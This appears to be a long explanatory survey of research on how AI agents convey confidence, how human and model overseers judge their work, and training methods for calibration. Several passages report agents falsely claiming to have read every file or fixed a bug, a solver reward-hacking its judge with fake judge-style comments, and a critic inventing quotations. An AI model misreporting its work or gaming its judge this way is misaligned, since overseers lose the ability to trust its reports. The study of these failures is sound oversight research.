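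A model that knows more facts isn't necessarily better at recognizing what it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong guesses.

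### Judging a long piece of work

An overseer of an agent needs to know whether hours of work came out right, and here the results vary much more.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which needed long web searches, and asked the models for a confidence figure after every step. The figure from the last step separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.85. It usually did better than comparing eight complete runs of the same task, and much better than internal probabilities. For Kimi K2.6, for example, the last confidence figure had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the usual measure of how predictable the model's own text was to it.

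Halfway through the task, however, no measure scored above 0.60. The agents kept changing direction. On one set of web-search questions, they did so at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times on average. In one run, an agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as its searches failed, then rose to 85% when it found the right person's page. The earlier doubts were about searches it had since abandoned. An overseer should therefore pay more attention to hedges in a final report than to doubts expressed during the task.

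Coding agents did much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that a proposed fix was correct for each of 100 demanding software tasks. A fresh copy of the model that had written the fix made each estimate, and it could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate after reading the fix | AUC before any work | AUC after reading the fix | AUC after looking for bugs |
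|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and after reading the fix they could barely tell good fixes from bad ones. All three did slightly better when they had seen only the task, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts a model from how hard the task is, which is similar to the trouble human reviewers have.

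Asking the models to look for bugs before they gave an estimate made them less overconfident. In one case, a model gave a failed one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later step would drop the new field from the output, and lowered its estimate to 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this request lowered confidence in good and bad fixes almost equally, which improved calibration without making the bad fixes easier to find.

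The research agents could judge their answers and the coding agents couldn't, likely in part because only the research agents could see whether they had succeeded. If a question asks for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador, an agent that finds such a person can confirm each detail. A coding agent that can't run the program has only its impression of the code to go on. This explanation is a guess, though, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

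Results from robot control fit the same explanation. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to move a robot arm, watched the result through cameras and sensors, and then reported whether they had succeeded. An agent using the OpenAI model Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and wrongly claimed success on three of those failures, so about 5% of its success claims were false, compared with about 27% for two set-ups that used Claude Opus. Models can therefore differ greatly in how often their success claims are false, even when they can observe the result.

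Overconfidence is the most consistent finding. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found it in every model they tested. Models that reason at length were no better than the others at predicting their own success, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through coding tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), agents estimated their chances of success before starting a set of command-line tasks. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the worst, a much smaller Qwen model, by about 40.

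Training may help a model know when it is wrong, but the agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) mainly learned which tasks they were likely to fail, not which attempts at a given task had gone wrong.

### Claims an agent could look up

Some false claims have little to do with how well a model can judge its own answers, because the agent's records already contradict them.

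In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they did it. The researchers counted a file as covered if the model saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of runs, the model missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 39 others.

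The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

The problem is also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, a developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added some code and said this "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code threw away every command it was supposed to run.

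A model can find many such claims by comparing a report with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra search the record and asked it whether a report contained any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and 93 when given detailed instructions on what to look for.

An agent doesn't have to estimate a probability for claims like these. The shop's agent may be unable to tell how likely its race-condition explanation is, but it can check its log to see whether it ever reproduced the fault.

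## Do the results carry over from ordinary users to overseers?

The results only partly carry over to overseers. Overseers who work hard to check a model can still accept its convincing mistakes, as ordinary users do. But the people in experiments who learned to interpret a model's wording did so because someone told them which answers were right, and overseers often don't get that feedback.

### How an overseer's job differs

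Most participants in the hedging experiments were lay people who judged short answers, many of which were wrong. An overseer may have to judge work that is too long to read in full and that they couldn't have done themselves.

People may also never find out whether the AI was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the results of financial or career advice can take years to appear, that a failed job application can have many causes, and that some historical and political questions are never settled. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give examples closer to oversight in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, including tasks with no answer key such as open-ended research and summaries of an agent's long coding session.

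Errors may also be much rarer than in experiments, which makes it harder for an overseer to improve on simply accepting everything. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are wrong. An overseer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers but also overturns a share $w$ of the right ones. Compared with accepting every answer, this changes accuracy by

$$p\,c - (1-p)\,w$$

If the model is wrong 25% of the time and the overseer corrects 30% of its errors, checking improves accuracy as long as the overseer overturns fewer than 10% of the right answers. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit is about 0.6%. Checking may still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but the overseer must very rarely overturn right answers.

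### Twenty minutes of research per question

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that come closer to real oversight. Participants judged answers in fields that few of them knew: surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023.

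In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Half of them also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer, to encourage them to consider both.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

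| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| People without the model | 55% (first guesses) | 73% (ten people, with online research) |

Neither kind of extra help produced a significant improvement in overall accuracy. In the first study, participants as a whole scored 71%, significantly less than if they had accepted the model's answer every time. In the second, each participant spent up to 16 hours on research but did no better than someone who deferred to GPT-4.

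The one benefit of the arguments for both answers was that people who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and the benefit did not appear on the second study's research questions. Experts thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The most worrying result is that participants in the second study became more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking online, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened among those who earned $15 for every correct answer. One participant, unable to work out a legal question, "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

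Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. But someone who searches for errors and finds none can reasonably become more confident. If a model is right 75% of the time and research exposes half of its errors, someone who finds nothing wrong should be about 86% confident in its answer. However, research that exposed half of the errors would have lowered average confidence in the wrong answers. Participants evidently exposed few errors, perhaps because they discounted evidence against the answer, or couldn't find or understand it.

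Seeing the model's answer first may have lowered some people's scores. Of the ten people who worked without the model, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answers may bring both strong and weak checkers closer to the model's own accuracy, but ten people are too few to tell.

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, finding that people who talked with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed its data in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that people did best on factual questions when they didn't talk to the model at all. On average, they exchanged 4.5 messages with it before correct answers and 5.6 before incorrect ones.

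Participants may therefore have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That improves accuracy even if they can't spot the model's errors, but the improvement shrinks as models become able to answer every question their users can. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though, because people probably also talk for longer about harder questions.

Neither of Recchia's studies tested hedges. Well-placed hedges could have helped participants decide where to spend their time. But if 20 minutes of research rarely exposes an error in surgery or evidence law, knowing which answer to research may not help a layperson much, though it could help an expert more.

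### Learning whom to distrust

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether overseers could learn from experience how far to trust a model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and let it make false claims. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer.

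The table shows how often the assistant won participants over in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong when they found out the right answers. Without that feedback, the assistant's accuracy made no significant difference to their trust.

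The 48% in the last row is striking because the last conversation in the third experiment was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the first two experiments, it was about a question on which the participant had been unsure. The assistant in the third experiment talked nearly half of the participants out of a right answer even though it had already been wrong four times in a row.

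Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes. The fourth experiment, which gave people feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record could therefore make a misleading model more persuasive. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference.

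Participants without feedback had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it only named an answer, it was no more persuasive when right than when wrong, so people must have picked up something from the conversation. But resisting one bad argument didn't make them warier of the next.

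Across all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth also depended on how confident the participant was in their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident and 17 points for someone who is 90% confident. An overseer whose task exceeds their knowledge is more like the person who is 50% confident.

How the models argued also gave clues about whether they were right. They used mathematics and general principles more often when they were right, and began by acknowledging the participant's view more often when they were wrong. Some clues may disappear as models improve. On the questions in the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 had abandoned its position in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations.

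These assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so the experiments can't show whether people would have noticed an honest hedge. A hedge in ordinary English has some effect even on untrained readers. Kim's participants became more cautious when they read "I'm not sure", although nobody told them which answers were wrong.

Without feedback, readers can't learn whether a particular model is right 60% or 90% of the time when it writes "probably", or whether its plain statements deserve their trust. They would have even more trouble interpreting a subtler signal, such as a slightly flatter tone.

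One remedy would be to let overseers practise on work whose quality is already known. The shop's owner could read the agent's reports on 50 old faults, decide which to believe, and then learn the true causes. This would work only if the agent's hedges meant the same thing for old faults as for new ones, but Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a hedge's meaning can change from one subject to another.

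### Setting two persuasive models against each other

Debate, an older idea that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, takes almost the opposite approach. Two models argue for opposing answers as convincingly as they can, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's false claims, making the truth easier to defend than a lie.

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to each question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. The debaters could read the story, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges heard from a single advocate, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

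| Judges | No help | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate when they watched a debate, but less accurate when they heard from only one advocate.

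When a judge hears only one advocate, the judge resists less as the advocate becomes more persuasive. The models were already fairly good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. A judge who always agreed with the advocate would be right only half the time.

With two advocates, persuasive skill on one side can cancel out skill on the other. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, like those of chess players, one for arguing the right answer and one for arguing the wrong answer. The chance that the judge picks the right answer is then

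$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{right}})/400}}$$

where $E_{\text{right}}$ and $E_{\text{wrong}}$ are the ratings of the two sides. Only the gap matters. If both sides gain 100 points, the judge is no more or less accurate than before. If the side with the right answer goes from 100 points ahead to 200, the judge's accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. In this experiment, extra persuasiveness did widen the gap in favour of the truth.

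It may have done so largely because the debaters could quote the story. Model judges did best with only the quotations, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with only the arguments. The arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need evidence that the judge can trust.

A single advocate assigned to the wrong answer half the time is also easy to beat. A real assistant argues for the answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always defers to it is as accurate as the assistant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal made this fairer comparison with model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree.

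Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections stayed about the same. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic. Further rounds of argument did not improve on a single critique.

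*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on human judges. Participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while a single advocate made no significant difference (51% before and 49% after).

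The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so debate can help people even when the debaters have no special access to the evidence. But 58% is not much better than guessing between two options. Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

Debate can also fail because a critic is persuasive too. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

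This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often accepted its claims.

Debate therefore doesn't refute the case for toning down uncertain claims, because it adds an opposing agent. The shop's owner normally reads only one agent's report, so a strong argument for a wrong diagnosis goes unchallenged. If a second agent argued that a retry after a timeout would leave the same trace for order 4417, the owner would have less need for the first agent to hold back, but would then need some way to check which explanation fits the logs.

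### When the overseer is another model

Models now do much of the checking, and they can also be fooled, partly by style. In the Redwood Research essay, agents' write-ups fooled the models checking them.

Several studies suggest that model judges mark answers down for hedging. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lee, Hwang and colleagues that model judges penalise expressions of uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models rated job applicants' answers with the same technical content but different tones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model found clear understanding in none of the hedged answers, but praised five confident ones for qualities such as exceptional competency. These counts are small and the models are old, but the results match the bias that *One Bias After Another* found in newer reward models.

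A judge can reasonably mark down a hedged answer if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong. But if the judge can see that the answer is correct, preferring a more confident one is a mistake.

Model judges can also favor formatting that adds no content. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias in model judges, compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model overseer may therefore be swayed by polish more than a person would be.

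Newer judges aren't clearly better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges 12 tests that changed features such as an answer's position or emotional tone. The typical 2026 model changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These averages cover many kinds of bias, so they don't show how much newer judges favour confident wording.

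Being able to check the facts doesn't always protect a judge either. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. It still failed the work, with a score of 0.70, after reading a false note that seemed to come from an expert. Without the note, it scored the same work 0.99.

Even if confidence-matched writing worked well for people, AI judges that penalise hedges could undermine it by rejecting good work that admits a doubt. Developers can test for this before they rely on a judge by showing it a correct answer with and without a hedge, then doing the same with a wrong answer. A good judge would reach the same verdict with or without the hedge when it can check the answer itself, and would give weight to the hedge only when it can't.

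## How could a model be trained to sound convincing only when it is right?

Developers can train a model toward this goal by rewarding it when its confidence, or the confidence its text produces in a reader, matches the accuracy of its answers. Experiments since 2024 show that this works on questions with known answers. In one small test, the training roughly halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted. But every method needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on a sample of questions, and the gains usually shrink in subjects that the training didn't cover.

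### A penalty for misstated confidence

The simplest approach is to train a model to state its confidence accurately as a number. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a careful solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 no matter how sure the model sounds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the reward depend on stated confidence as well. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

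$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier penalty, a long-established way to score forecasts. Suppose a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90%, the penalty is 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.81 = 0.57$$

If it states 30%, the expected penalty is

$$0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$$

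No other figure has a lower expected penalty than the true one, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

The other term, $c$, is a bonus for right answers, meant to keep the model accurate. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.21. With the bonus, a model that states its true chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right. It is 0.09 for the 30% answer and 0 for a deliberate mistake.

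Some other penalties that favour honest forecasts would fail here. One is the logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. For the 30% answer, the expected penalty is 0.61, about twice the expected bonus of 0.30, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and admitting it is wrong. A larger bonus would fix this case but not the answers least likely to be right, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

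Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They also tested the model on six sets of questions that it hadn't trained on.

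| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | New question sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 37 points | 0.50 | 54% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56% | 21 points | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and its calibration on new questions was worse than before training. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, co-author Isha Puri says that with ordinary training, models "become more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

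The reward improved calibration more than discussing uncertainty did. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the discussion, which made its responses less than half as long.

But an AUC of 0.69 is only about as good as Ben's in the earlier example, and Ben still missed one error in four. On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUC of 0.72, although they were badly calibrated. RLCR did better on the new question sets (0.68 against 0.60). So on familiar questions, RLCR mainly made the model's stated confidence better calibrated, without giving the model more information about its errors than its internal probabilities already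 contained.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier penalty more directly. Before a model writes a confidence figure, it assigns a probability to each possible figure from 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing $i$%, ConfTuner adjusts the model to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 30% as its confidence. The loss is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$, but it would fall to 0.09 if the model always wrote 30%. Training on a single answer can therefore correct how likely the model is to write each possible figure. The method needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, whereas earlier methods had to estimate a target confidence, for example from repeated samples.

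Li, Wu and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other question sets. The average calibration error fell from 28 points to 11 for a Llama model, from 44 to 19 for a Ministral model, and from 38 to 29 for a Qwen model. On grade-school maths problems, the Qwen model's error didn't improve.

Both methods would add a confidence figure to the shop's bug report without toning down the rest of it.

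### From one figure to a whole report

A long report also needs a separate confidence score for each claim. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train models to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The shop's agent might give 10 to the count of double charges and 4 to the race condition.

During training, another model checks each sentence against web pages about the topic and rates how factual it is. In one version, the writing model gets more reward the closer its own scores for the sentences come to those ratings. In another, it learns from pairs of responses that contain the same sentences, with the checker's ratings in one and random incorrect scores in the other.

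The reward in the first version uses a logarithmic penalty, which penalizes extreme mistakes especially heavily. Raising confidence in a false claim from 90% to 99% doubles this penalty but increases the Brier penalty by only about a fifth. Rewards based on the simple or squared difference between confidence and factuality also improved the scores, but by less.

This reward doesn't penalise a false sentence with a low score, so a model could in principle do well by writing obvious falsehoods and scoring them 0. RLCR's bonus for right answers removes this weakness. The researchers added smaller rewards for other qualities, such as informativeness, and found that the responses stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

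For comparison, they used LUQ, a method that samples several responses and measures how much they agree. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on short biographies, which it hadn't trained on. The correlation measures how well the scores ranked sentences by factuality, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | Calibration error | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for scores | 24 points | 0.01 |
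| LUQ | 30 points | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, trained with rewards | 11 points | 0.69 |
| LoVeC, trained on pairs | 6 points | 0.67 |

Trained models ranked sentences slightly better than LUQ did and were much better calibrated. They were also about 20 times faster because they didn't need repeated samples. On another set of topics, the untrained model had a calibration error of only 6 points but a correlation of just 0.09. Like Anna's constant 60%, its scores were about right on average but almost useless for identifying which sentences to doubt.

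Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, put the confidence into the wording instead, without retraining the model that wrote the answer. Their method, RALC, works on a finished answer:

1. It estimates the model's confidence. The most reliable estimate came from sampling 20 responses and measuring how many shared the most common meaning.
2. It corrects that estimate with a formula fitted to a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. If the model is usually overconfident, the formula lowers the figure.
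3. It looks up the corrected figure in a list of hedges. Three models have rated how confident a statement sounds with each hedge, so the list shows both the average rating and how much the ratings vary.
4. It gives the five closest hedges to another model, which rewrites the answer to sound that confident.

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on the answers of five open models to three sets of questions. It reduced the calibration error of the wording by up to 58%, and a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn the truth by up to 66%. RALC did better than telling the model to hedge when unsure, and better than giving the rewriting model the confidence estimate without a list of hedges.

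However, the readers in these tests were the same three models that had rated the hedges. The researchers checked the models' ratings against existing human ratings, but people might still react differently to the rewritten answers. The correction in step 2 raises or lowers confidence without changing how the answers rank, so if the model makes the same mistake in all 20 samples, RALC will rewrite that mistake to sound sure.

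### Training on a listener's decision

A confidence figure doesn't capture everything that makes an answer convincing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore trained models on whether a listener would accept the whole answer, so that tone and detail counted as well as explicit hedges. They used open models from 2023 and 2024. Their method, LACIE, works as follows:

1. A model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, with instructions to express its confidence.
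2. A program extracts the short answer from each response and compares it with the answer key.
3. The program replaces the short answer with a placeholder wherever it appears in the response. The researchers added this step because the listener model found it hard to ignore what it already knew, even when told to.
4. The listener model reads what is left and gives a probability of accepting the answer. If this is above the median for the training data (0.66), the response counts as accepted.
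5. The program compares responses to the same question. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are equally good, rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst.
6. Preference optimisation adjusts the speaking model so that the better response in each pair becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. The researchers used about 14,000 pairs.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives these four responses:

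| Response | Correct? | Listener model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra. Parliament has met there since 1927." | Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| "Perhaps Sydney, but I'm really not sure." | Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
| "Canberra, maybe? I'm only guessing." | Right | Rejects | Third |
| "Sydney, without a doubt. I lived there for years." | Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

The four responses form six pairs. One is a tie, so the model can learn from the other five.

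LACIE uses only this order, but attaching points to it shows when a model should try to convince. Let both of the best outcomes be worth 1 point, a rejected right answer $b$ points and an accepted wrong answer 0, with $b$ between 0 and 1. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average if the listener accepts it and $(1-p) + bp$ if the listener rejects it. Acceptance is better only when

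$$p > \frac{1}{2-b}$$

If $b$ is 0.5, the model should sound convincing only when it is more than about 67% likely to be right. The threshold is at least 50% for any value of $b$, so the shop's agent should never make a diagnosis sound convincing when it is only 40% likely to be right.

However, the ranking places "Perhaps Sydney" above "Canberra, maybe?", although only Canberra is right. In principle, a model could always reach the top rank by deliberately giving a wrong answer and sounding unsure. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the trained models were generally about as accurate as before on the questions they still answered.

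### Did people accept fewer wrong answers?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested one of the models, Mistral-7B, on five annotators recruited online. The researchers presented the model's answers to trivia questions as a teammate's, and the annotators accepted or rejected them. After leaving out questions whose answers the annotators knew, the researchers had 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

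| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

False acceptances fell by 47%, a significant difference, while false rejections hardly changed. The share of accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 64%. These results are encouraging because the model had trained only with a simulated listener. But there were only five annotators, and different people judged the two models' answers, so differences between the annotators could have affected the results.

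Part of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In the automatic tests, Mistral-7B gave no answer to 0.8% of questions before training and 25% after. If it abstained as often in the human test, about 20 of the 78 responses contained no answer for people to accept, which could account for much of the fall in false acceptances.

The abstentions were surprising because every response in the training data contained an answer. They were mostly well placed, since the original model had done much worse on the questions the trained model declined. But an abstention gives the overseer nothing to check. If the shop's agent replied "I don't know", the owner wouldn't hear about the race condition, which still has a 40% chance of being the cause. The chat version of Llama 3 70B abstained on only 4.6% of questions after LACIE, up from 2.3%.

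The researchers also classified the wording of 100 responses without knowing which model had written them. After training, the model hedged more and gave fewer details when it was wrong, and gave slightly more details when it was right. It sometimes took an authoritative tone that was almost rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

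LACIE checks the short answer but not the details around it, so it rewards a model for inventing a memory that makes a right answer convincing. The shop's agent could learn to keep its made-up millisecond figures whenever its diagnosis was right, and the owner would then be wrong to treat such details as evidence. Longer training could also teach a model to exploit quirks of the listener model that people don't share.

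### Rewarding text that leads to good forecasts

Accepting or rejecting an answer is a crude measure of what a reader believes. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead reward a model for text that lets readers make good forecasts.

The first step is to give the model some ability to express doubt. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarises them, expressing more confidence in claims that appear more often. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, for example, the summary might give that band a 90% chance of being the answer. The first model then learns to write such summaries in one attempt.

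In the next stage, the model writes a paragraph about a topic without knowing the exact question that will follow. A reader model sees the paragraph and the question, lists the possible answers and gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Suppose the double charges must come from either a race condition or a retry after a timeout, with chances of 40% and 60%. A one-sided report that leaves the reader 95% sure of the race condition earns an expected reward of

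$$0.4 \ln 0.95 + 0.6 \ln 0.05 \approx -1.82$$

A report that leads the reader to the correct 40% and 60% earns about −0.67, which is better.

The reward also falls when a report is too vague. If the evidence supports 90% confidence in one cause, a report that conveys this earns about −0.33 on average, while one that leaves the reader 50% confident earns −0.69. A model trained this way has a reason to tell the owner about order 4417, as long as the report also explains how much that evidence shows.

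The logarithmic score is safer here than it would be in RLCR. The reader forecasts the answer to a fixed question, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a wrong answer and admitting that it is wrong.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on trivia and compared it with a version trained only to be factual. Both people and simulated readers made significantly better-calibrated forecasts from the new model's paragraphs, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more so. The readers' confidence also varied widely between answers, so they weren't simply applying the model's average accuracy to every answer.

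The model expressed many of its doubts as percentages, which are easy to interpret, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether a model can convey confidence through tone or words like "probably". The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, but an overseer's own knowledge may be a useful check.

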